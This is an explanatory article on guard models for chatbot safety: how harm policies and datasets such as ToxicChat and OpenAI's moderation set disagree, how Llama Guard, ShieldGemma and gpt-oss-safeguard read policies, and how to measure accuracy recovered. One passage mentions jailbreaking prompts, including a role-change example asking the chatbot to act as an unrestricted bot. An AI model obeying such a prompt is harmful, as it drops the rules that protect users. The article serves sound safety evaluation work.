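# Giving guard models the target dataset's own harm policy: how much accuracy it recovers

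## What is a harm policy, and why do safety datasets disagree about harm?

A guard model is a classifier, separate from the model that answers the user, that labels a prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. Whoever runs the chatbot decides what to do when content is labeled unsafe. OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* mentions filtering the content, sending the request to a reviewer and intervening with the account.

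Early tools of this kind were built to moderate online comments. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a text for toxicity, insults, profanity and threats. Newer guards are themselves language models. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a model with seven billion parameters. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained the model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house red team had labeled, and kept the rest for testing.

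A harm policy is the written standard for labelling content as unsafe, with its categories, boundaries and exceptions. Its taxonomy is the list of harm categories, with or without definitions. The field has no common harm policy. Companies write their own, and so do the researchers who build public test sets, so a guard model trained on one policy is routinely tested against labels that follow another.

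### What a policy decides

A harm policy sets the categories of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy, which has five top-level categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Llama Guard's taxonomy has six: violence and hate (one category), sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Content that fits none of a policy's categories is safe under that policy, even if readers find it unpleasant.

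A policy also has to specify which content within a category counts as harmful. OpenAI, for example, has defined "violence" in different ways. The card published with its 2022 test set defines the category as content that promotes or glorifies violence, or celebrates the suffering or humiliation of others. The current *Moderation* guide defines it as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. A sober battlefield report is safe under the older definition and unsafe under the newer one. So matching category names between two policies does not make them equivalent, a point Inan and colleagues raise about earlier attempts to compare moderation tools.

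Policies also contain exceptions, which can reverse the label that the category alone would suggest. Markov and colleagues exempt sexual material in medical or educational contexts, hate speech quoted for commentary, and neutral depictions of violence in context. Other rules make a seemingly harmless response unsafe. If a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, Llama Guard's policy counts any response that does not link to appropriate health resources as unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive. The category name, "suicide and self-harm", does not convey this requirement. Operators also write exceptions for their own industry. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare startup that wants to allow general wellness explanations and refuse diagnostic prescriptions.

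### The test sets and their definitions

Two public datasets recur throughout the literature on guard models, and they differ in almost everything.

The OpenAI Moderation evaluation set holds 1,680 texts. Markov and colleagues took them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from model output, so most of them do not read like requests to a chatbot. Annotators labelled each text by OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy, with a yes-or-no flag for each of eight categories: the five top-level ones plus sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence. Evaluators who need a single label usually count a text as unsafe if any flag is positive. According to OpenAI's card, a missing flag means the label is unknown, so reading it as "safe" is a guess.

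For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 inputs from real users of the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in the spring of 2023. They labelled only the user's opening message, as either toxic or not. Four researchers annotated the inputs, and at least three had to mark an input as toxic for it to get that label. About 7% of the inputs are toxic. The definition comes from Zampieri and colleagues' 2019 work on offensive language in social media. Lin and colleagues say their notion of toxicity covers offensiveness, sexism, hateful speech and "some other undesired content", a phrase that leaves a good deal to the annotators' judgment. The annotators agreed 96.11% of the time on a trial batch of 720 inputs, but agreement would be high even by chance, since two people who each marked a random 7% of inputs as toxic would agree on about 87% of them.

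Some of the ToxicChat labels also came from software. To save work, Lin and colleagues ran the first 7,599 inputs through Perspective API and labeled the 4,668 with very low scores as non-toxic, without human review. They estimated from the trial batch that this filter missed one toxic input in 48, and they used only the human-annotated part of the dataset in their own evaluation. Testing guards on the whole dataset partly measures how well they match Perspective API's definition of toxicity.

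Three more datasets appear in later experiments:

- *BeaverTails* (2023) has more than 330,000 question-answer pairs, and its annotators judged each pair as a whole for harmlessness across 14 harm categories.
- WildGuard's dataset (a guard model has the same name) consists of synthetic single-turn dialogues with separate labels for the user's prompt and the model's response, under a taxonomy that Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, count at 13 subcategories.
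- Aegis 2.0 also labels prompt and response separately, and its 21 subcategories, by Hoover and colleagues' count, extend to commercial concerns such as copyright, unauthorized advice and high-risk government decisions.

All of these labels are supposed to follow a stated definition. Labels that don't follow it are a separate problem, which is serious in some datasets.

### One request, two correct labels

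Suppose a user asks a chatbot where to buy a pistol without a background check. The request is unsafe under Llama Guard's policy, whose category for guns and illegal weapons covers anything that could help people acquire, make or use such weapons illegally. It is safe under OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy, because it isn't sexual, hateful, harassing or related to self-harm, and it neither depicts nor supports physical violence. If the user had added that the pistol was for shooting a neighbour, the message would be unsafe under both policies. A guard that flags the original request has understood it and applied Llama Guard's policy correctly, but an evaluator who scores the guard on OpenAI's labels will record a false positive.

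OpenAI's taxonomy also has a harassment category, which covers content that may torment or annoy a real individual. Llama Guard's taxonomy has no specific guidance on harassment, as Inan and colleagues acknowledge, so a personal insult without a slur or a threat can be unsafe under OpenAI's taxonomy but safe under Llama Guard's. ToxicChat's annotators also treated jailbreaking prompts as toxic, a category that neither taxonomy names. These prompts try to trick the chatbot into dropping its rules, and one of the annotators' examples merely asks it to pretend to be an unrestricted bot called Peebo.

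OpenAI has since closed the weapons gap with an "illicit/violent" category, which its current guide says covers advice on illegal acts that includes references to violence or to procuring a weapon. Yet OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, which covers the September 2024 moderation model, still reports results on the public test set from 2022. A dataset's labels reflect the policy its annotators used, even after the publisher changes its policy.

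### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

To see what such disagreements do to a score, one needs the usual measures. Call an item a true positive (TP) if the guard flags it and the dataset labels it unsafe, a false positive (FP) if the guard flags it and the dataset labels it safe, and a false negative (FN) if the guard passes it and the dataset labels it unsafe. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

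$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged items that are labeled unsafe, recall is the share of items labeled unsafe that the guard flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

Here is an invented dataset of 1,000 prompts whose labels follow a policy like OpenAI's of 2022. The guard's own policy resembles Llama Guard's.

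| Kind of prompt | Number | Dataset's label | Label under the guard's own policy | Guard's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content that both policies forbid | 180 | unsafe | unsafe | 160 unsafe, 20 safe |
| Personal insults | 20 | unsafe | safe | 20 safe |
| Requests for illegal weapons | 60 | safe | unsafe | 60 unsafe |
| Harmless prompts | 740 | safe | safe | 30 unsafe, 710 safe |

Against the dataset's labels there are 160 true positives, 90 false positives (60 weapons requests and 30 harmless prompts) and 40 false negatives (20 insults and 20 real misses). Precision is 160/250 = 0.64, recall is 160/200 = 0.80, and F1 is 320/450 = 0.71. If the same verdicts are scored by the guard's own policy, the weapons requests become true positives and the insults no longer count as false negatives. That leaves 220 true positives, 30 false positives and 20 false negatives, for an F1 of 440/490 =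 0.90. Of the 130 errors counted against the dataset's labels, 80 are therefore policy disagreements.

F1 depends on a threshold. Most guards produce a score between 0 and 1 for each item, and someone has to choose the value above which an item counts as unsafe. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) removes that choice. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, notes precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ at each step, and adds up

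$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

A guard that ranks every unsafe item above every safe one scores 1. A guard that ranks items at random scores roughly the share of unsafe items in the dataset, which is 0.07 for ToxicChat.

The same tool can score very differently on the two measures. On the prompts in Meta's test set, Inan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation API had an AUPRC of 0.764 but an F1 of 0.389 at a threshold of 0.5. Precision at that threshold was high (0.874), but recall was 0.250. The API ranked unsafe prompts fairly high but scored most of them below the threshold.

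If a dataset's labels were stricter than the guard's policy across the board, lowering the guard's threshold would recover much of the lost F1 without a new written policy. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem when the dataset's policy leaves out a category that the guard flags. For example, OpenAI's 2022 labels don't count weapons requests as unsafe. If a guard gives those requests high scores, they are false positives at any threshold low enough to catch most of the unsafe items, which lowers AUPRC as well as F1.

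### How far definitions explain the scores

The weapons category shows how large the effect can be. On Meta's weapons prompts, Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.798 for Llama Guard and 0.035 for OpenAI's API. Meta's full collection has 166 weapons prompts and 7,228 safe ones, so random scoring would give about 0.022, barely worse than the API. At a threshold of 0.5, the API passed most of the weapons prompts, with a recall of 0.057 and an F1 of 0.041. OpenAI's taxonomy had no category for these requests, so the low scores are weak evidence that its classifier was poor.

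Markov and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this effect when they compared their model with Perspective API. On hateful content in OpenAI's own test set, OpenAI's model had the higher AUPRC, 0.797 against 0.691. On the "toxic" label of Jigsaw's dataset of online comments, Perspective scored higher, 0.977 against 0.930, although OpenAI had used part of Jigsaw's data in training. The researchers took the fact that each model did better on its own developer's dataset as evidence that the taxonomy used in training should match the one used in evaluation. However, their comparison on Jigsaw's data was only approximate, because they had no "toxic" category and used harassment instead.

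More recent guards still score very unevenly across datasets. Suleymanov and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4, a later model in Meta's series, on samples of several hundred items or fewer and report an F1 of 0.85 on PKU-SafeRLHF (another set of safety annotations), 0.66 on WildGuard and 0.49 on ToxicChat. The WildGuard guard model scored 0.82 on its own dataset and 0.53 on ToxicChat.

Definitions may not explain all of such a drop, because the datasets also differ in other ways. A guard trained on chatbot prompts may do worse on web text because the writing is unfamiliar. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model, RoBERTa-base, separately on each of six existing datasets and tested it on ToxicChat. The best of the six, a set of abusive conversations with chatbots, gave an F1 of 0.516, while training on ToxicChat itself gave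 0.721. They attributed the gap to domain, meaning the kind of text. But each training set also had its own definition of harm (one was a set of film reviews), so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from the text and how much from the definition. Careless labels also cause errors that no definition will remove.

Some guard models accept a written policy as part of their input, so an evaluator can test this more directly by changing only the definition of harm and keeping the guard and dataset the same. The dataset under test is the target dataset, the policy its labels are supposed to follow is the target policy, and the policy the guard learned in training is its default policy. If the definition is the problem, supplying the target policy should raise the score. In the invented example, a guard that followed the target policy perfectly would stop flagging the 60 weapons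 requests and start flagging the 20 insults. F1 would rise from 0.71 to 360/410 = 0.88, and the remaining 50 errors would be the guard's mistakes rather than differences in definition.

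## How does a guard model read a policy at inference time?

The simplest way to give a language-model guard a harm policy is to write the policy into its prompt, next to the content. A guard meant to judge content by a policy in its prompt is called a policy-conditioned guard. Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard all take a policy as text, but they differ in how much of a policy fits into the prompt and in what they compute from it.

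A short invented policy makes the differences easier to see. It belongs to a health chatbot and has three rules:

- Illegal drugs: a reply is unsafe if it helps someone make, buy or use an illegal drug.
- Dosing: a reply is unsafe if it recommends a dose of any medicine.
- Emergencies: first aid for a suspected overdose is safe, even if another rule forbids it.

The test case is a reply that tells a bystander to give an unconscious person one dose of naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. The reply breaks the dosing rule but counts as safe under the emergency rule.

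### Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues build each Llama Guard prompt from four parts:

1. The task type is a sentence that tells the model to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
2. The guidelines are a numbered list of harm categories, each with a plain-text description of what is safe and unsafe within it.
3. The conversation has one or more turns.
4. The output format requires "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, for unsafe content, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

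The model reads all this and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the guard's score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first token. The score is available before the model outputs a category or reason.

In this format the guidelines for the health chatbot would read:

```
O1: Illegal Drugs.
Should not:
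- Help someone make, buy or use an illegal drug.
Can:
- Give first aid for a suspected overdose.
```

O2: Dosing.
Should not:
- Recommend a dose of any medicine.
Can:
- Give first aid for a suspected overdose.
```

The emergency rule has to appear twice because the format is a list of unsafe categories, with no place for a permission that spans them or a priority between them. A policy's author can still write a priority into a category's description, as Meta did when it limited its criminal planning category to content that fits none of the others. The model may not follow such an instruction, however. The guidelines can also include examples, and Inan and colleagues tried two to four per category, some of them safe content that resembles a violation.

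The same model can check a text against one category of the policy at a time. The evaluator puts a single category in the prompt, takes the first-token probability as its score, and repeats this for each category, so OpenAI's test set, which has eight categories, needs eight runs per text. Each category can then have its own threshold. The task is also harder, because a violent text counts as safe when the prompt lists only hate. On OpenAI's categories, Llama Guard did worse in this mode than at plain safe-or-unsafe labelling, and Inan and colleagues note that it does not distinguish hate, threatening hate and violence.

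### Teaching the model to read the list

Listing categories in the prompt is of little use if the model has learned to ignore them. If every training example had listed the same six categories, the model could have produced the right labels without using the list. Inan and colleagues therefore altered the training data in two ways. In some examples, they removed a random number of categories that the content did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the content did violate and changed the label to "safe".

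Here is how that would work for a request to buy a pistol without a background check, if the annotators had marked it only as a weapons violation:

| Training example | Categories in the prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All six | unsafe |
| Unviolated categories dropped | Guns and illegal weapons; violence and hate; sexual content | unsafe |
| Violated category dropped | The other five | safe |

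The request is identical in all three rows, so the model can label all three correctly only by checking whether the list includes the weapons category. Dropping unviolated categories as well produces short lists with unsafe labels. If only violated categories were dropped, a short list would indicate a "safe" label, and the model could learn to judge by length. Inan and colleagues also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise which number means weapons.

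This should teach the model to apply a known category only when the policy includes it. It prepares the model less well for a policy with new content, because both alterations only remove whole categories from Meta's own six. Neither changes the definition under an existing category name or adds an exception that reverses a label. A model could do well on such data by checking which category names are present and paying little attention to their descriptions.

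The new label can contradict the categories left in the prompt. In the last row of the table, the prompt still lists criminal planning, which covers help with crimes that no other category covers. With the weapons category removed, an illegal gun purchase arguably falls under criminal planning, yet the new label is "safe". Inan and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained without these alterations, so their paper doesn't show how much the alterations helped.

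Meta has since released three more generations. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as the latest. It can judge images as well as text, but its prompt has the same four parts and replaceable list of categories. The default list now has 14 entries, which NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* traces to a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. A developer can supply the category names alone or add full descriptions. Meta's default descriptions cover only what AI models should not create, so a developer who wants exceptions has to write them. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* gives the original model's first-token scoring method for the third generation too.

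### ShieldGemma

Google's ShieldGemma checks content against one guideline at a time. The prompt described in *ShieldGemma* (2024) tells the model that it is a policy expert, gives it the content and the guideline, and asks whether the content violates the guideline. The answer has to start with "Yes" or "No". The guideline is that a prompt "shall not contain or seek generation of" the harmful content when the model is checking user input, and that the chatbot "shall not generate" it when the model is checking a response.

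The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

$LL$ is the log-likelihood that the model assigns to a token. $T$ is a temperature and $\alpha$ a smoothing constant, and raising either one pulls the score towards 0.5. For its published results the ShieldGemma team set $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, which reduces the formula to

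$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. With $\alpha = 0.1$ added to each of the two probabilities, it would be 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. The prompt also includes an instruction to walk through the reasoning, but only after the "Yes" or "No", so the reasoning can't affect the score.

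The health chatbot's policy becomes two guidelines and needs two runs:

```
"No Illegal Drugs": The chatbot shall not generate content that
helps someone make, buy or use an illegal drug. First aid for a
suspected overdose is permitted.
```

"No Dosing": The chatbot shall not generate content that recommends
a dose of any medicine. First aid for a suspected overdose is
permitted.
```

The ShieldGemma paper takes the highest score across all the guidelines as the verdict for the whole policy. On OpenAI's test set, it runs each text against OpenAI's original category definitions and again takes the highest score.

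Taking the maximum score limits what a policy can express. If the dosing guideline lacked its exception and the naloxone reply scored 0.9 under it, a separate guideline about emergencies could not lower the result, because adding a number to a list never lowers its maximum. Every exception therefore has to be written into the guideline it limits. The model may also have had little training on guidelines that contain exceptions. The hate speech entry in Google's taxonomy allows positive references to protected groups, but the hate speech guideline in the published training prompt omits that sentence.

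Putting both guidelines into one prompt would let them refer to each other, but according to a reply in the Hugging Face thread *Checking multiple policy rules*, ShieldGemma was trained with a single policy per prompt and its developers do not expect it to do well with several. Another participant describes a dramatic drop in performance when their team tried using several.

The newer *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) judges only images. Its prompt has a marked slot for the user's own policy and an instruction to follow the policy's specific language without adding interpretation. The model uses the same scoring formula. Each request still contains one policy; the library described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* accepts a list of policies but builds a separate prompt for every pairing of image and policy. Google trained the model on three policies (sexually explicit, dangerous and violent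 content) and says it has not specifically trained it for others. For text, the 2024 models are still the latest listed on Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma give their verdict in the first output token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a policy-reasoning guard, meaning it writes out how the policy applies to the content before giving a label. OpenAI released it in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

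The developer puts the policy in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for instructions, and the content to classify in the user message. A line in the system message sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, with medium as the default. The model then writes its reasoning in one channel and its answer in another, so a program can read the label without parsing the reasoning.

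The policy's author also chooses the form of the answer. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests a bare 0 or 1, a label with the number of the violated rule, or a label with a short rationale. It recommends four sections for the policy itself: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The health chatbot's policy could look like this:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
Decide whether the chatbot's reply violates this policy.
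Answer with 0 or 1 only.

DEFINITIONS
Overdose first aid: steps a bystander can take before help
arrives, including giving naloxone.

VIOLATES (1)
R1. Helps someone make, buy or use an illegal drug.
R2. Recommends a dose of any medicine.

SAFE (0)
R3. Gives overdose first aid. R3 takes precedence over R1 and R2.

EXAMPLES
"Give one dose of naloxone and call an ambulance." -> 0
"Take two of these tablets every four hours." -> 1

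Answer (0 or 1):
```

The emergency rule now appears once, and its priority is explicit. In its guide, OpenAI tells policy writers to state which rule takes priority when rules conflict and to avoid words such as "generally". The guide's sample spam policy gives each item two labels, one for spam in the content and one for a request to produce spam, and lowers the severity by one level in unclear cases. Neither of the other formats would easily allow this.

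The main omission is a graded score. The guide's longest answer format includes a confidence field, but the model fills it with a word such as "high". The labels are enough to compute F1 but not AUPRC. An evaluator could use the probability of the final 0 or 1 as a score, but the written reasoning has probably settled the answer by then, so most of those probabilities would be near 0% or 100%.

OpenAI says the model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but in early testing 400 to 600 tokens worked best. A prompt can contain several policies at once, though this causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy", according to the guide. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content to send to a model of this kind.

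The training also differs from Llama Guard's. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. No successor to gpt-oss-safeguard seems to have appeared. OpenAI has instead published ready-made policies for the existing model, beginning with the set announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

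### Accepting a policy and using it

Some guards don't take a policy as input. The classifiers behind OpenAI's moderation API are trained on thousands of labelled examples, and OpenAI notes that such a classifier is never given the policy behind its labels. WildGuard's standard prompt is a fixed set of questions about harm and refusal. WildGuard also returns a yes or no without a probability, as the *ShieldGemma* paper notes, so there is little to adjust afterwards. An evaluator who wants such a guard to follow a target policy has to retrain it or, if it reports categories, ignore the ones the policy leaves out.

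Other guards accept the policy text but still judge by categories learned in training. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on user-written rules, including Qwen3Guard-Gen from Alibaba's Qwen team. According to the appendix, Qwen3Guard-Gen received the rules as context but kept its fixed safety taxonomy, and the researchers counted its "Controversial" and "Unsafe" verdicts as violations. Many rules that a business might write, such as a ban on discussing refunds, have no counterpart in a taxonomy of harms. The larger version flagged 6 of 267 violations on one of the two test sets, but it is impossible to tell from this result whether the rules had a small effect on the verdicts or none. YuFeng-XGuard, also in the comparison, accepts new categories at run time, so the researchers gave it one that meant "violates any of the supplied rules".

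A guard model accepts a policy if its prompt has room for one, but the prompt format doesn't show whether the model uses the policy. The model uses it if its verdict changes when an edit to the policy changes the correct answer.

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both let a developer replace the policy in the prompt, but their training focused on a handful of categories. OpenAI's guide classes them as "prebaked" models with built-in definitions and fixed taxonomies, which is a fairer description of their training than of their prompts.

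A Hugging Face user, celmore25, reported a problem outside those categories in *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*. The user had written a policy for a bank's chatbot that forbade politics and any engagement with competitors of JP Morgan. In the test conversation, a customer asked about savings rates and then about doing the same with Goldman Sachs, and Llama Guard 2 repeatedly returned "safe".

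A reply from Meta's Llama team acknowledged that the model might generalise poorly to categories far from ordinary content moderation. With the original policy, the probability of "unsafe" was 0.020. It rose to 0.148 after the team rewrote the category to forbid any mention of competitors and named Goldman Sachs as one. When they also tried adding a note to the end of the conversation saying that it engaged with a competitor, the probability was still only 0.202. This is a single message, but the scores show that the guard responded to the policy without applying it properly, since the rewrite raised the probability about sevenfold but left it far below 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 would have produced the right verdict with the rewritten policy, but a developer would need labelled examples to know to set it there.

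## How is the gain from the target policy measured, and what did the first test find?

To isolate the effect of the target policy, an evaluator has to keep the guard, the dataset, the scoring rule and the rest of the prompt fixed. Each version of the policy text is an arm of the experiment, and six arms cover the main possibilities.

| Arm | Policy text in the prompt | Compare with | What the difference measures |
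|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | None, only the question whether the content is unsafe | – | – |
| Default policy | The guard's own categories | No policy | The value of restating what the guard learned in training |
| Target names | The target policy's category names | Default policy | The effect of a different list of categories |
| Target definitions | Names, definitions and exceptions | Target names | The effect of spelling out the boundaries |
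| Definitions with examples | The same, plus a few labelled texts per category | Target definitions | The effect of the examples |
| Irrelevant policy | A policy of equal length on another subject, such as library fines | Target definitions | The effect of the policy's content, apart from its length |

The main result is the score with the target definitions minus the score with the default policy. The other arms help to explain it.

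The irrelevant policy is a control, because any long text in the prompt may shift a guard's scores. A guard that followed a policy on library fines would flag almost nothing in a harm dataset as unsafe, and its AUPRC would fall towards the share of unsafe items. If its AUPRC stays almost as high as with the target definitions, the guard is judging mostly by what it learned in training.

Examples need a separate arm because, besides conveying the policy, they show the guard what the dataset's texts look like and how its annotators handled close calls.

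The scoring rule matters because researchers treat the same dataset in different ways. *Granite Guardian* (2024) uses only the human-annotated part of ToxicChat and counts an input as harmful if its toxicity or jailbreaking label is positive. The *ShieldGemma* team fed OpenAI's test texts to its guard as chatbot output with an empty user message, while Inan and colleagues classified the same texts as user prompts. Subtracting one paper's score under the default policy from another paper's score under the target policy would mix the effects of these choices with the effect of the policy.

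Evaluators who report F1 should also fix the threshold in advance, because a new policy can raise or lower all of a guard's scores without changing their order, which would change F1 but not AUPRC.

### Recovered share

A gain of 0.05 is large if the guard was 0.06 short of its best possible score and modest if it was 0.30 short. The recovered share puts the gain in proportion:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{target score} - \text{default score}}{\text{reference score} - \text{default score}}$$

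The target score is the guard's score with the target policy, and the default score is the same guard's score with its default policy. The reference score should be the best score that this guard could reach on the dataset. In the invented example of 1,000 prompts, the guard had an F1 of 0.71 under its default policy and could have reached 0.88 by following the target policy perfectly. If supplying the target policy had raised its F1 to 0.78, the guard would have recovered 0.07 of a possible 0.17, or about 41%.

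Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) use the same ratio in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they call it "performance gap recovered". They fine-tuned strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones and measured how much this closed the gap between the weak model and the strong model's full ability, defined as its performance when fine-tuned on correct labels. A share of 100% meant that the weak labels had worked as well as correct ones. For a guard, the equivalent reference point would be the same guard fine-tuned on the target dataset's own labels.

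The ratio is unreliable when the gap between the baseline and the ceiling is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that each problem in a 500-problem maths test moves accuracy by 0.2 points, which can matter when the gap is small. The ratio is invalid if the baseline scores higher than the supposed ceiling, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes.

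### Llama Guard on OpenAI's test set

Inan and colleagues ran part of this experiment in 2023 with the original Llama Guard and OpenAI's 1,680 texts. They tested the guard without adaptation, which presumably means with Meta's six categories in the prompt, then with OpenAI's categories, and then with OpenAI's descriptions and two to four examples per category. They reported only AUPRC, and included the score of OpenAI's own moderation API for comparison. They did not calculate recovered shares. The shares in this table use the API as the reference.

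| Guard and prompt | AUPRC | Gain over default | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, no adaptation | 0.837 | – | 0% |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories | 0.847 | 0.010 | 53% |
| Llama Guard, descriptions and examples | 0.872 | 0.035 | 184% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.856 | 0.019 | 100% by definition |

The calculation for the categories is

$$\frac{0.847-0.837}{0.856-0.837} = \frac{0.010}{0.019} \approx 53\%$$

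and for the examples it is 0.035/0.019, or about 184%. Since the published scores have only three decimals, rounding alone leaves the 53% anywhere between 47% and 58%.

A guard can't recover more than all of the loss that a policy mismatch caused, so the 184% means that the API's score is not a ceiling for Llama Guard on this dataset. The API is a different, smaller model that makes its own mistakes. OpenAI trained it for this taxonomy, but that did not make it accurate in every category. On the public test set, Markov and colleagues measured AUPRCs for their 2022 model that ranged from 0.970 for sexual content to 0.606 for graphic violence. Inan and colleagues also describe the API they tested as having eleven categories, three more than the dataset's labels, and they used its highest score across all eleven.

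A better reference score would probably be higher, which would make the shares smaller. For example, if Llama Guard fine-tuned on labels like OpenAI's reached a hypothetical 0.95 on these texts, the categories would have recovered 9% of the gap and the examples 31%. The real reference score is unknown because Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on another dataset, ToxicChat, but not on OpenAI's labels. "About half the gap" describes how close Llama Guard came to one competitor, and is a poor estimate of how much of the policy mismatch the new categories removed.

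The experiment also has no run without a policy and none with an irrelevant one. It is unclear whether the prompt in the run that scored 0.847 contained only category names or also descriptions. In their results table, Inan and colleagues label that run as using OpenAI's categories, but in the text they attribute the improvement to a taxonomy "with a short description". The further gain of 0.025 came from the examples alone if the prompt already included descriptions, and from descriptions and examples together if it did not.

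Inan and colleagues don't say where they got the examples, either. They used two to four for each of eight categories, or 16 to 32 in total. If those came from the test set and stayed in it, the guard had been given the answers to up to 2% of the test.

### Is a gain of 0.010 more than noise?

Inan and colleagues published no confidence intervals. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, compared several ways to calculate one and recommended two simple formulas. One of them treats the AUPRC, here $\hat\theta$, as a proportion:

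$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}$$

The $n$ is the number of unsafe items, because recall can take only as many values as there are unsafe items to find. According to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), OpenAI's test set has 522 unsafe texts and 1,158 safe ones. With $n = 522$ the 95% intervals are:

- 0.805 to 0.869 for Llama Guard without adaptation;
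- 0.816 to 0.878 with OpenAI's categories;
- 0.843 to 0.901 with descriptions and examples;
- 0.826 to 0.886 for OpenAI's API.

All four intervals overlap, and each extends about 0.03 either side of the score. The gap between the unadapted guard and the API is only 0.019, so a new sample of texts could easily have shrunk it to nothing or reversed it, which would have made the recovered share enormous or meaningless.

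Overlapping intervals do not settle whether a gain is real, however. All of Llama Guard's runs used the same texts, so a sample that happened to be hard would have lowered every score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences between two runs question by question for this reason. The standard error of a difference between two scores is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\rho\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

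where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores from one sample of texts to the next. With no correlation, the standard error of the gain from categories would be 0.023, more than twice the gain. To reach the usual 5% significance level, the gain of 0.010 would need a correlation of about 0.95. The gain of 0.035 from descriptions and examples would need only about 0.33.

Two runs of one model on the same texts should correlate strongly, so the larger gain is probably more than sampling noise. The smaller gain could be real or just noise. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, similarly notes that on a few thousand items, an accuracy gap of two percentage points between models is often within the noise.

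Anyone with the guard's score for each text could check whether the gain might be an accident of sampling. They would draw 522 unsafe and 1,158 safe texts at random with replacement, calculate the difference in AUPRC between the two runs on that draw, and repeat this a thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the gain is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Boyd and colleagues advise drawing the two classes separately, as here, though they found that bootstrap intervals of this kind tend to be slightly too narrow on small datasets.

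AUPRC is also sensitive to a few texts at the top of the ranking. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that correcting a mistake among high-scoring items raises AUPRC more than correcting one further down. Suppose a guard ranks all of OpenAI's test texts perfectly, except that one "safe" text gets the highest score of all. Precision at the $k$th unsafe text is then $k/(k+1)$ instead of 1, and the loss in AUPRC is

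$$\frac{1}{522}\sum_{k=1}^{522}\frac{1}{k+1} \approx 0.011$$

That single text lowers the score by more than Llama Guard gained from OpenAI's categories. The guard may not be wrong about it, since a text with a missing flag may still contain a violation that nobody labelled.

A replication also shows how uncertain the 53% estimate is. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, ran Llama Guard with its default taxonomy on OpenAI's test set and measured an AUPRC of 0.845, compared with the 0.837 that Inan and colleagues measured without adaptation. The model and dataset were the same, so the difference of 0.008 presumably comes from details of the prompt or the code. If 0.845 is the right starting point, OpenAI's categories added 0.002 and recovered 18% of the gap to the API. That estimate is no better than 53%, because it mixes scores from two implementations, but it shows that a small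 change in the starting score can greatly change the result.

### Scores for single categories

Llama Guard scored lower on OpenAI's test set when it checked one category at a time, partly because in that mode a guard gets no credit for flagging a text that violates a different category.

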